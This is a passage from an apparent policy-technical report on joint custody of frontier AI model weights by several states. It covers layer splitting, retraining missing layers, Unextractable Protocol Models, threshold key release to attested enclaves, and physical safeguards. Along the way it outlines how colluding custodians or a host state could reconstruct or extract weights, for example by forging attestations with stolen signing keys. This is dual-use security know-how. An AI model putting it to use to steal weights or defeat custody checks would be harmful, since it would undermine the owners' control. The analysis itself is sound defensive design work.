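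The owners would also have to keep intermediate results secret, even though revealing them would save time. Xie and colleagues attacked three earlier fine-tuning systems that revealed such results. They used the internal values for a single batch of 32 texts to build a copy of the secret adapter that matched the original's answers on 99.2 percent of test inputs. When a system revealed only the final scores, the copy still matched on about 94 percent.

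## Can each party hold some of the model's layers instead?

Model splitting avoids nearly all of the slowdown of MPC and HE. No custodian can run the model alone, and nobody ever needs to hold a full copy, even during training. But the layers are unencrypted, so the split protects the model only as long as retraining the missing layers costs more than a thief can afford.

### How a split model runs

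Martic and colleagues describe a training step for two parties. Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest.

1. Alice runs the data through her layer.
2. She sends the results, called activations, to Bob.
3. Bob completes the forward pass, measures the error and runs the backward pass through his layers.
4. He sends Alice the gradients, which show how her activations affected the error.
5. Alice completes the backward pass through her own layer.

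Large developers already divide models by layer among their own machines, a method called pipeline parallelism. They feed in each batch of data in small portions so that all the groups of GPUs can work at the same time. Joint owners would put the groups in different countries.

The parties exchange far less data than under MPC. In a model shaped like the largest Llama 3.1, the activations for one token are 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes, and the gradients are the same size. By the earlier estimate, MPC would need 10 gigabytes per token, about 150,000 times as much. A training step on 10 million tokens would occupy a modern transatlantic cable for 13 milliseconds instead of 33 minutes. With the 70-millisecond round trip added, a step that takes a quarter of a second in one building would take about a third longer. The delay would matter less for larger steps.

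During inference, each new token must pass through every custodian's layers before the next one can start. With one party in London and one in New York, a single conversation could run at no more than 14 tokens per second. Passing each token around all nine of Forethought's founders would take roughly a third of a second. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) cites working examples. Petals, a system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, ran one with 70 billion weights at about six tokens per second, and a public project trained a 7.5-billion-weight model in pieces over the internet.

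### The cost of completing the model

Retraining the missing part of a split model from the part one holds is called model completion. Martic and colleagues define its hardness as a ratio, calculated for the fastest retraining method available:

hardness = expected cost of retraining to a given performance ÷ original cost of reaching that performance

The ratio can't exceed 1, because a thief can always ignore the layers it has and train from scratch. The target can be the model's best performance or a point on the way there. Suppose an untrained network misclassifies every image and the finished one misclassifies 30 percent, so the halfway target is a 65 percent error rate. If the original training reached 65 percent on day 2 and 30 percent on day 100, a thief who needs 40 days to reach 30 percent faces a hardness of 0.4. For the halfway target, the hardness is the thief's time to reach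 65 percent divided by two days.

The researchers trained several networks, replaced one layer or block of layers with random numbers, and retrained. They assumed the thief had all the training data and every other weight. The networks were two photograph classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three game-playing agents. A3C and Rainbow learned Atari games, and IMPALA learned tasks in a three-dimensional game world.

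Full recovery of either image network took about 40 percent of the original training cost. Recovering only part of the performance often took much less, especially for ResNet50. The number of missing weights hardly mattered. A larger and a smaller AlexNet, which differed about tenfold in their number of weights, showed no significant difference in how hard they were to recover. A custodian therefore doesn't gain much security just by holding the layers with the most weights.

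The game-playing agents were harder to complete, because an agent with a missing layer plays badly and can't produce good games to learn from. Retraining became much easier when the researchers gave Rainbow a record of moves by the fully trained agent. This could matter for language models, which developers usually finish with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that trained these agents. A custodian with a large archive of the finished model's answers would have a similar record.

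The 40 percent is an upper bound on the hardness. Martic and colleagues tried four ways of retraining, and write that much faster ones probably exist. Their retraining schedule may also have raised the figure. Developers reduce the size of the adjustments in stages, and the error of an image network usually falls sharply after each reduction. For ResNet50, the last reduction came after 45,000 batches of images in the original training and after 20,000 in the retraining, or 44 percent as many. A thief might have finished sooner by making that reduction earlier.

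The networks also date from 2018 or earlier, and none was a large language model. Few researchers have followed up on the idea since. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* noted that little work had been done on splitting models for shared control and called for more proofs of concept.

### Language models with layers missing

ResNet50 was easier to complete partially than AlexNet, probably because it is a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the numbers it receives instead of replacing them. If one correction is missing, most of the information still gets through. Today's language models are residual networks too.

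Researchers have tested how many layers they can delete to make language models smaller and faster. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 could lose up to about half its layers before its answers to knowledge questions collapsed. Each model was repaired after the deletions with at most 328 million tokens of further training, about one six-thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 2. Smaller models tolerated less, and Qwen models collapsed after losing about 20 percent of their layers. Removing a single layer does even less damage. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) tested 31 layers of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and reports that 21 of them could each be deleted on their own with perplexity rising by less than half a point.

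Removing layers harms mathematics and programming much more. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, deleted a quarter of the layers of several models and retrained them on a single GPU. The score of an 8-billion-weight Llama on school mathematics problems fell from 79.3 to 0.9 percent, and retraining raised it to at most 51.5 percent, even when the training used problems of the same kind. The pruned models made mistakes in simple sums and left brackets unclosed in computer code.

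| Study | Model | Layers removed | Result after removal and any repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov and colleagues | Llama 2, 70 billion weights | Up to about half | Little loss on knowledge questions |
| *The Structural Scalpel* | Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 30% | 91% of the original's average score |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 25% | 51.5% on school mathematics, down from 79.3% |
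| Shrestha and colleagues | Minitron, made from Llama 3.1 | 50% | About half the original's score on school mathematics |

The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 result comes from *The Structural Scalpel* (2025), which also found that the model kept 95 percent of its score with a fifth of its weights removed.

These experiments closed the gap left by the missing layers, whereas a thief would fill it with new ones, and a state could do far more retraining. Minitron was retrained on about 94 billion tokens, less than one percent of the number used to train Llama 3.1, and Shrestha and colleagues say their results don't show that recovery is impossible. The evidence suggests that a thief could quickly restore much of a model's general knowledge, but would have to spend considerably more to restore the reasoning ability that makes a frontier model valuable. Nobody seems to have measured how much more by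 rebuilding the missing layers of a large language model with a major developer's data and computers.

Smaller experiments suggest that the data and the number of known layers matter. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) describes an attempt to rebuild 1.05 billion weights of Mistral-7B from small sets of questions and answers, which left the model much less accurate than the original. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) kept the first layers of image networks with up to 11 million weights, reset the rest and retrained. The more layers they kept, the fewer labelled images they needed.

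Owners can split the layers in a way that makes it harder to complete the model. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) compares several ways of choosing a quarter of a Llama model's layers to delete. On a test of understanding pronouns, the model scored about 70 percent without a block of deep layers, but 54 percent, close to guessing, without certain middle layers. Deleting those middle layers had little effect on perplexity, so owners would have to test many abilities before deciding who holds which layers. Removing neighbouring layers together also did more damage than the sum of removing them separately, which favours giving each custodian one continuous block.

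### What a custodian sees of the others' layers

A custodian that knows the numbers entering and leaving the missing layers can do better than retraining them blindly. If a layer only multiplies by a matrix, the custodian can solve for its weights, as an eavesdropper on NVLink could. *SLIP* (2024) sets this up as a system of linear equations. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 17 million unknown weights, and each token supplies 4,096 equations, so in principle 4,096 tokens, about eight pages of text, are enough.

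A block of a language model also contains activation functions and attention, so a thief can't solve for it directly. But the thief can train a replacement to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Each token provides thousands of correct numbers to learn from, compared with one correct next token in ordinary training, and the thief has to train only the missing block.

With two custodians, the one who holds the last layers can more easily reconstruct the other's. If Bob holds them and is also a user of the model, he can send in any text and see exactly what Alice's layers output. Alice knows what she sends to Bob, but she sees only the finished answer. As with MPC, the owners should keep the scores of the possible tokens out of that answer. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that recovered an entire layer of commercial models by querying them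 and reading such scores. The copy was almost exact, apart from multiplication by an unknown matrix.

Adding more custodians doesn't remove the problem. Suppose nine founders each hold a block, and the holders of the second, fourth, sixth and eighth blocks collude. They see what enters and leaves the third, fifth and seventh blocks. They also see what leaves the first, whose input is the user's text, and what enters the ninth, whose output is the answer. These four founders could therefore copy the other five blocks one at a time, although the agreed quorum is six.

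The parties could hide the activations with random masks. In SLIP's protocol, a trusted party adds a mask to the activations before sending them out and later subtracts the mask's effect, which it has to calculate in advance. Joint owners don't have a trusted party, and using an enclave as one would bring back the dependence on chipmakers.

### Unextractable Protocol Models

Long and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research designed Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs) for volunteers who train a model together over the internet and later share the income from it. A dishonest volunteer could join, copy one block, leave, and rejoin under another name to get the next. UPMs constantly change the blocks so that copies taken at different times don't fit together.

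Suppose there is one weight on each side of a boundary. A multiplies the input by 6 and B multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply by 30. At intervals, A picks a random factor, multiplies its own weight by it and sends the factor to B, who divides its own weight by it. Both then delete the factor.

| | A's weight | B's weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| After a factor of 2 | 12 | 2.5 | 30 |
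| After a further factor of 4 | 48 | 0.625 | 30 |
| A's weight from the second row, B's from the third | 12 | 0.625 | 7.5 |

In the real system, each factor is a random matrix that mixes all the activations at the boundary, and the receiving party applies its inverse. For the model the researchers tested, each matrix is 2,048 by 2,048. When both parties are up to date, the matrix and its inverse cancel exactly, so the model's answers don't change.

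The residual structure makes layers easy to replace, but here it helps the owners. Each block passes its input along to its output, so some of its weights depend on the random matrices at both of its ends. A thief therefore needs all the blocks from almost the same moment. Suppose the thief controls a thousandth of the volunteers' computers, and the system runs ten copies of each of ten blocks. By Long and colleagues' formulas, the thief would almost certainly have every block after 1,000 rounds without the changing matrices, but would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance with them.

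The method adds little overhead. With new matrices every 30 seconds, inference took about 3 percent longer and used 10 percent more GPU memory. Training took 1.6 percent longer. The owners would have to train with an optimizer such as Muon, because Adam stores squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs needed to convert them. Over many rounds, rounding errors would also degrade a model that stores its weights at low precision, so each party keeps a more precise copy on disk and applies the changes to that. In tests, the model's predictions were almost unchanged after 10,000 rounds.

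They then simulated a theft by assembling a Llama model of about a billion weights from layers that no longer fitted together. At first it predicted text about as badly as an untrained model. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 percent of the tokens needed to train the model from scratch, and a stricter target of 17 took about 80 percent. In this test every boundary between layers was mismatched. When only a few were mismatched, the best retraining settings were closer to those of ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that such a model is easier to repair.

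UPMs help joint owners against a thief who breaks into the custodians' sites one after another, perhaps over several years, because the layers stolen first no longer match those stolen last. Changing the shares in MPC has the same purpose.

The changing matrices don't stop a custodian from keeping its own layers and retraining the rest. The custodian's layers are compatible with each other at any given moment, and the retrained layers can adapt to whatever matrices are at the boundary. Long and colleagues list this attack but don't measure it. They consider an attack very likely out of reach if it costs more than a tenth as much as the original training, which is a reasonable assumption if the attackers are volunteers but not if they are states.

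UPMs also don't stop custodians who together hold all the layers from combining them on the same day. If there are only two custodians, one can save a copy of its own layers at every change and then complete the model by stealing the other's layers once, at any time. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that no group controls more than a small share of the computers. If a coalition controlled a third of the computers in a system with ten randomly assigned blocks and three copies of each, the same formulas give it about a 77 percent chance of getting every block within three rounds.

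A thief can also make old pieces fit directly. If the same text passes through a boundary at two different times, the two sets of activations differ only by the matrices added in the meantime, and a thief who has both sets can solve for those matrices. Long and colleagues consider identical inputs extremely unlikely to recur, and propose checks to catch participants who fake activations. But a custodian that is also a user could submit the same few thousand tokens twice, and these would look like any other request.

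Attacks on similar disguises are a reason for caution. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) broke several published schemes in which an enclave disguises a model's weights before an ordinary chip calculates with them. These schemes reorder and rescale the columns of a matrix or add simple masks. The attack combined different disguised versions of the weights with the public model from which the secret one was made. It wouldn't work directly on UPMs if the owners trained their model from scratch, because the matrices in UPMs mix the columns much more thoroughly and there would be no public original. But the designers of the broken schemes, like those of UPMs, had tested them against the attacks they could think of. Long and colleagues tested UPMs only in simulations on a single machine.

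### Retraining gets cheaper

Even if completing the model always took 40 percent of the computation used to train it, that amount would fall as algorithms improved. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 40 percent is 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given performance about sixfold per year. After one year, the thief would need about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. With 10,000 GPUs at the speed assumed earlier, that would take 8 days instead of 46 and, at $3 per GPU-hour, cost $5.6 million instead of $33 million.

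The thief may not get the whole saving, because some of the progress comes from new network designs and the stolen layers use the old one. With the same progress, an outsider could after a year train an equally good model from nothing with about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the owners' lead shrinks even if nobody steals anything. The owners' loss from splitting the model is the difference between the number of operations the outsider needs and the number the thief needs.

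Model splitting therefore protects best against members without large data centers or good training data. Forethought's plan is meant to prevent the United States from defecting, but the United States is the member that could most easily afford to complete the model. It could also afford to train a comparable model alone, so it would gain less by cheating than a poorer member with the same ability to retrain.

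### Absent custodians and spare copies

If each layer exists in one place, every custodian has a veto, and a fire in one data center can destroy part of the model. The others would then have to recreate the missing layers, which is meant to be expensive enough to deter thieves.

Giving the same layers to several custodians solves this but weakens the protection. Under a 6-of-9 rule, every group of six must have all the layers between them, and every group of five must lack at least one. Any two different groups of five have at least six members between them, so they can't both lack the same layer. There are 126 possible groups of five, so the model must be split into at least 126 pieces.

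The largest Llama 3.1 has exactly that many layers (126). Each layer would go to the four custodians outside one particular group of five, so each custodian would hold 56 layers. Any five who colluded would lack only one layer, and because a language model usually loses little when one layer is removed, they would have nearly the whole model. With secret sharing, five shares would reveal nothing about the weights.

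A better arrangement is to give each custodian 14 layers and keep encrypted backups of all of them, with the key divided by secret sharing so that any six custodians can recover it. Five colluding custodians would then lack 56 layers. All nine would have to be online in normal operation, and the backups would be used only in emergencies. But once six custodians had opened the backups to replace an absent custodian's layers, they would together have a full copy of the model.

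Backups also conflict with UPMs. A copy of one custodian's layers stops working with the others' layers as soon as the matrices change, which happened every 30 seconds in Long and colleagues' inference test. The custodians could run several live copies of each block, as Long and colleagues do, but that would give a thief more places to steal it from. Or they could save all their layers at the same moment and store them encrypted, but a thief could then ignore the changing matrices and try to steal the backup key.

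## Can the parties release a shared key only to an approved enclave?

If the custodians split a model by layers, a member that can afford to retrain the missing layers can still rebuild it. They can instead use threshold key release, in which they encrypt the whole model, divide the key among themselves, and send their shares only to an enclave that each of them has checked. This adds little overhead, and the model runs as fast as in any other enclave. But honest custodians can't tell when a host has secretly compromised its machine, so they would send their shares to a compromised machine too.

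### Starting a model with five states

Suppose states A, B, C, D and E own a model, any three of them can start it, and the servers are in A. The states first agree on a policy that names the exact software by its hash, the oldest firmware they accept, the approved processors, and the purpose and length of the session. Each state compiles the software from source code on its own computers and checks that the hash matches, because it would otherwise have to trust whoever compiled it. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* recommends that this software contain only the program that runs the model and the parts needed to start and check it, with remote login disabled. Limiting the software in this way also leaves the states less code to read.

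All five parties sign the policy, and each stores a copy on its own server. Each server ignores any policy that arrives with a request, since the host could have written it.

The key should come from an enclave, so that no person ever holds it. The enclave that trained the model picks a random key, encrypts the weights with it and divides it by Shamir's method. A quorum of three needs a parabola. In a toy version with remainders after division by 101, the key is 64 and the curve is:

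f(x) = 64 + 17x + 5x²

The shares of A to E are 86, 17, 59, 10 and 72. Anyone with the first three can recover the key by calculating 3 × 86 − 3 × 17 + 59 = 266 and subtracting 101 twice, which gives 64. The shares of B, C and D need different multipliers: 6 × 17 − 8 × 59 + 3 × 10 = −340, and adding 101 four times gives 64 again. The enclave encrypts each share so that only one state can read it, then erases the key and the curve.

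To start the model, the machines do the following:

1. A's operators start the confidential virtual machine with its GPUs. The software inside generates a fresh key pair. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the enclave holds the private key that decrypts it.
2. Each state's server sends the enclave a random number that it has never used before.
3. The enclave hashes the five numbers together with its public key, and the CPU includes this hash in its signed attestation. The GPUs supply their own reports.
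4. Each server checks the signatures, the revocation lists, the firmware and the software hash against its copy of the policy. It also checks that the attestation covers its own random number and the enclave's public key.
5. If everything matches, the server encrypts its state's share with the enclave's public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
6. With three shares, the enclave rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPUs.

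The random numbers prevent A from presenting an old report. The public key prevents A from using a valid report from another machine, because only the enclave that made the report can decrypt the shares. If A records the encrypted shares, they become useless when the virtual machine shuts down and its private key disappears. The policy also has to reject virtual machines that the operator is allowed to move to another server while they run, an option that both Intel and AMD offer.

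A state could sabotage a start by sending a false share, which would produce the wrong key. The enclave would detect this because the file wouldn't decrypt. If all five states have sent shares, the enclave can try all ten groups of three. The false share is the one that appears in none of the groups that work.

An enclave that rebuilds the key can also calculate all five shares, so the states should use each set of shares for only one file. To reuse their shares, they can encrypt each file's key under a joint public key. Each state then keeps its share, applies it to the encrypted key, and sends only the result, which the survey *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020) calls a partial decryption. According to the survey, early schemes of this kind needed a trusted dealer to create the joint key, but here an enclave could create it.

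Companies already sell systems that release a single owner's key only to an approved enclave. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a model provider encrypts its weights, one verifier checks the machine, and one key broker releases the key. If that broker fails, nobody can restart the model. With five brokers, any three of which can release the key together, the model can still be restarted when two are offline.

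The start itself is quick. Eight encrypted GPU links, at about 10 gigabytes per second each, would carry a terabyte in 12.5 seconds, or in 36 seconds at the slower loading speed that Asad and Grunseid measured. The disks may be slower still. A single fast drive that reads 10 gigabytes per second needs 100 seconds, so the operators would have to spread the file over several drives to load it faster.

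### Training with new keys and constant restarts

Training uses the same protocol but runs it many more times. At the start of a run on 100,000 GPUs, each state's server would have to check 12,500 CPU reports, one per enclave, and 100,000 GPU reports. If each check took 5 milliseconds, one processor core would need about nine minutes, and a 64-core server would need under ten seconds.

Failures are harder to handle. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour, day and night. Officials could not approve every restart, so the servers would have to send shares automatically to any replacement machine that matches the policy. A state would withdraw its consent by switching off its server, and under a 3-of-5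 rule three states would have to do so to block the next restart.

The training enclaves would create a new key for each checkpoint, split it, and store the five encrypted shares next to the file. They would need a response from the states to load a checkpoint into a new enclave, but not to save one. A thief who obtained one key could open only that checkpoint. The states could also retire an old checkpoint by deleting their shares of its key, and nobody could open the file once three of the five had actually deleted theirs. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* treats each new model key as a change that the operators register and approve, which is practical for an occasional new model but not for hourly checkpoints. So the states would have to approve the software that creates the keys and let it run unattended.

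Software updates need fresh approval too. During a run of several months, the states would have to approve many versions, some of them urgently, as with the fixes for Mior and Skyfall. They would also have to remove old versions from the approved list, or A could restart a server with the flaw that an update was meant to fix.

If all 12,500 enclaves had the same key, a thief could take the whole checkpoint by breaking into the weakest one. The states could instead encrypt each slice of the weights with its own key and send each enclave only the key for its slice. If the model spans 50 servers, a compromised server would then reveal 2 percent of it. But if A could forge one machine's attestation, it could pose as the replacement each time a server failed and get the key for a different slice. With a failure every half hour, it could collect all 50 slices in about a day, unless the states tied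 each slice to particular processors.

Existing software lets parties check each other's enclaves. In the joint-training system that NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing* documentation describes, every participant checks the attestation of all the others, and the whole system shuts down if one protected site fails. On a frontier run, a single expired certificate could therefore stop 100,000 GPUs, so it would be better to exclude only the failed server. The system also skips sites that don't use confidential computing, but joint owners would have to refuse them. *SRAS* (2024) describes a scheme closer to what joint owners need. The parties negotiate one policy listing the approved hardware, and each then checks the others' enclaves against it on its own premises.

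### What people have built

Each part of the design has run in some system, but nobody seems to have published a test that combined a key split among several owners with a large model running on GPUs.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the closest test of joint approval, a 2024 pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The institute wanted to test a model on confidential questions without seeing the weights, and Anthropic wanted to allow this without seeing the questions. The pilot used public stand-ins for both secrets, with GPT-2 as the model and five rows of a biology dataset as the questions. A researcher wrote the test program using invented data in the same format. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the program, and an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it.

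With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds for the transfer and the run. People spent most of the time writing and approving the computation, even though the model was tiny and neither side needed to protect it. Five governments reviewing a frontier model's software would take far longer. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, emphasise that either side could refuse any computation. Each had this veto because it held something the test needed, so the pilot didn't require a divided key. The two sides also relied on Nvidia's and Microsoft's attestation services, but rival states would want to run the checks themselves.

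The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) demonstrated a way to withdraw access to a leased model. The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, worked with the company Mithril Security to build a system in which a borrower runs the model on its own machines but can't read the weights. The owner can see how much the borrower uses the model and switch it off remotely. The system ran on Intel CPUs, and the institute said it was too slow to deploy as it was and needed defences against known hardware attacks. The institute suggested that the United States could lease models to allies this way. That would give one state all the control, so joint owners would need an off-switch controlled by a quorum.

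In September 2026 the company Opaque released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for the same kind of lease. The model's builder and the organisation that runs the key service sign a policy, and the service encrypts the key to a fresh public key from the enclave, as in the protocol above. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Opaque's Imran Siddique describes a small test in which the service released the key to software with the approved hash and refused it to software with a different one. Both requests used synthetic attestations and a placeholder key.

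Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that Opaque also ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The 91 public tests check only the program's logic and do not verify GPU signatures. The standard's two signatures are a start towards joint control, but five states would need to add the divided key. Kovacs (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, that Anthropic had bought Opaque. Other states might hesitate to rely on key-release software from an American AI developer, but they can read the open standard and write their own version.

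In *System and method for privately hosting machine learning models and collaborative computations*, Rademacher, Gharibi and colleagues (2026) patented a divided key for AI models. According to the patent, an enclave alone isn't enough for joint owners because it protects a virtual machine from the host but can't protect the machine's co-owners from each other. One party's key server runs in an enclave, and the other's runs on its own premises. After attestation, both parties have to take part in a small MPC protocol to unlock the master key. MPC is fast enough here because the parties use it only on a short key.

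Google divided the decryption key for an advertising service between two coordinators, which were meant to be separate organisations. Browsers sent encrypted reports about which advertisements led to purchases, and advertising companies added up the reports inside enclaves in their own cloud accounts. Each coordinator released its part of the key only to software with an approved hash. The coordinators also recorded which reports an enclave had processed, so an advertiser couldn't restart the enclave to process the same reports again. States that jointly own a model could count its use in the same way, on their own servers. In October 2025 Google announced that it would retire the advertising features behind the service because few companies had adopted them.

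The messaging app Signal lets users recover an account key with a short PIN, and enclaves limit the number of guesses. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that divides each secret among Intel, AMD and Amazon enclaves at three cloud companies, so breaking one kind of enclave isn't enough to expose a secret. Recovery takes about a third of a second. Signal had rolled out part of the system to millions of users when the paper was published. All the companies involved are American, so five states would need a wider choice of hardware.

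The oldest example relies on people. Since 2010, ICANN, the organisation that manages internet addresses, has held ceremonies to use the master key of DNSSEC, the system that lets computers verify that an address record is genuine. The key stays inside tamper-responsive devices at two guarded sites in the United States. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, and at least three must be present to activate a device. They follow a published script on camera, and the device then signs the next few months' working keys. In February 2020 a ceremony had to wait until a locksmith drilled open a jammed safe. That April, when the pandemic stopped travel, several volunteers gave their safe-deposit keys to ICANN's staff and watched remotely. A joint project would need its own rule for such emergencies, and whoever could declare an emergency might be able to bypass the quorum.

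### What a quorum can't prevent

The table shows how the protocol handles eight events when the servers are in A.

| Event | Result under a 3-of-5 rule |
|---|---|
| A thief copies the encrypted file | The file stays unreadable |
| A and B secretly pool their shares | Two shares reveal nothing about the key |
| A runs altered software and requests the key | The other states refuse, unless A can forge the attestation |
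| A replays encrypted shares from an earlier session | The new enclave can't decrypt them |
| A breaks the machine and requests an ordinary session | **A gets the weights** |
| Three states rebuild the key on an ordinary computer | **They get the weights** |
| The approved software has a hidden way to export weights | **Whoever knows of it gets the weights** |
| B changes its mind during a session | The model keeps running |

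A can defeat the protocol alone by attacking the machine. Suppose A has used a method like TEE.fail to extract the signing key of an approved processor. It requests an ordinary session, perhaps to translate documents. It then creates a key pair on a laptop and uses the stolen signing key to sign a report that describes a sound enclave holding that key pair. The other four states check the report, find nothing wrong and send their shares to the laptop. Pogorelec makes the same point about Opaque's standard, that a valid signature can't show whether someone has already taken the signing key out of the hardware. With a method like DDRop, A could skip the forgery and read the weights from the real enclave's memory.

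A larger quorum doesn't help. Under a 5-of-5 rule, the four honest states would all approve the session, and A would add its own share. Short sessions don't help either, because A could copy all the weights in one. The quorum rule only controls when the model may run, so preventing copying depends on the hardware. The other states would have to keep A from tampering with the servers from the time they arrived, since A could extract a signing key long before the first session.

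Three colluding states can combine their shares outside the enclave because secret sharing does not require one. Each state's server checks the attestation only because its owner has programmed it to. The states could make collusion harder by storing each share in a sealed device that releases it only to an approved enclave. Each colluding state would then have to break its own device, but all five would have to trust the devices' makers.

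Siddique points out that attestation also can't show that the approved software is harmless. A hidden export would be hardest to find in closed-source components such as CUDA.

Once the shares have arrived, no state can take its share back. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a procedure for operators to disable key release in an emergency, but this only prevents new starts. To stop a running model, someone has to shut down the machine or the software has to stop itself. Opaque's standard requires the enclave to renew its authorisation at fixed intervals, and to stop serving and erase its key if a renewal fails. For joint owners, it would also have to erase the weights from the GPUs. Siddique warns that the enclave needs a suitable source of time, and that the published program alone doesn't prove that a real machine erases its memory.

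The states could tie renewal to use instead of time. The enclave might require three new signatures after every million tokens, and the model would stop if A blocked the messages. B still wouldn't have a veto, because A, C, D and E could renew without it. Blocking renewal would take refusals from three of the five states. The states could require more signatures for renewal than for starting, but then a few broken connections could interrupt the model. Whatever rule they chose, a host that had broken the enclave could ignore it and keep the model running.

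### MPC between enclaves of different makers

All of these designs bring the whole key and all the weights together in one machine. A stronger variant combines enclaves with MPC. Each party's enclave, made by a different company, receives only a share of the weights, and the enclaves run the model by exchanging messages. If one party used an Intel enclave and the other an AMD enclave, a host that broke into just one of them would find only random-looking numbers.

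The enclaves would also address two weaknesses of plain MPC. First, most fast protocols are secure only if the parties follow them. Attestation lets each party check that the others are running the agreed program, so a party would have to break its own enclave to cheat. Second, a quorum could pool its shares. Its members would also have to break their enclaves to do this, as long as the states never held those shares outside enclaves. An enclave could also serve as the dealer for systems like Sigma and FuseFSS, though it would need more protection than the other enclaves.

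The owners would still have to accept the slowness of MPC. Das and colleagues' speed estimate for Sigma with a 70-billion-weight model implies that a 500-token page would take 25 hours. A GPU enclave using threshold key release would write it in well under a minute. Enclaves would slow Sigma further, because moving the 1.4 terabytes of keys needed for each token over an encrypted link to the GPU would take 140 seconds. Training a frontier model this way would be as impractical as with plain MPC.

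Buying machines from different makers also gives limited protection, because TEE.fail and DDRop both worked on Intel and AMD processors. A host with both machines in its building could attack them with similar equipment. To prevent this, the states would have to put the machines in different countries, which could add minutes per token if an ocean lay between them. The fastest MPC systems also run on Nvidia's GPUs, so both parties might still depend on one maker.

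A faster compromise would put half of the model's layers in an enclave in A and half in an enclave in B, with a separate divided key for each half. The model would run at nearly normal speed, apart from one round trip between the two sites per token. If A broke its own enclave, it would get half the layers and would have to retrain the rest or break into B's enclave. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

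## How can several states guard the machines together?

With threshold key release, a host that secretly tampers with a single server can get the weights even if every other state follows the rules. The other states therefore need their own people and devices around the machines from the day the servers arrive until the last chip is destroyed. They also have to protect more than the servers that run the model.

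| Object | What an attacker could do with it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Key modules | Extract a custodian's key share | A casing that erases the keys |
| Servers | Read the memory or steal a signing key | Casings and guards |
| Network links | Record traffic, or send out a copy on an extra cable | Encryption and alarmed conduits |
| Spare parts | Alter a server before it replaces a broken one | A sealed store that several states watch |
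| Discarded processors | Extract the signing key and pose as an approved machine | Removal from the approved list, then destruction in front of witnesses |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for defending against the strongest outside attacker an AI developer might face, one with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. It calls for interlocking double doors at every entrance, radio shielding around the racks that process the weights, and at least two authorised people in the room at all times. Guards must answer an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is out, or 15 if it is locked away. Links between sites need two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, and in a joint project two rival states could supply one each.

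Joint owners could adopt nearly all of this, but the draft assumes that the developer's own government is not the attacker. It even suggests that developers may need that government's help to vet their staff. If the host state is the attacker, its police respond to alarms, its grid supplies the power and its courts can order the doors opened.

### Casings that erase their keys

Banks and governments keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, small computers that use a key without releasing it in readable form. The US standard for these modules, FIPS 140, has four security levels. *Certificate #4558* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, places the IBM 4770, a card that plugs into a server, at the highest level.

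A fine mesh of conductors surrounds the card's electronics. If someone pierces it, the card erases its secrets in less than a millisecond and never works again, according to IBM (2023). The same happens if the temperature falls below about −38 °C or rises above 90 °C, or if the battery runs down. The cold limit matters because a chilled memory chip keeps its contents longer after it loses power. The card reacts more mildly to smaller disturbances. Between 83 and 90 °C, for example, it stops working but keeps its secrets, and it resumes when it cools.

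A custodian could keep its key share in such a card. The 4770 can import and export keys in parts using Shamir's method. Its certificate was due to expire on September 21, 2026, so a new project would look for a module certified under FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard.

Nobody has publicly broken a current Level 4 device, although researchers did break an older IBM model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counts only four such devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, and notes that the makers publish little about their defences. The lack of public attacks is weak evidence that these devices are secure, because an intelligence service that broke one would keep quiet. The paper judges that nation states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

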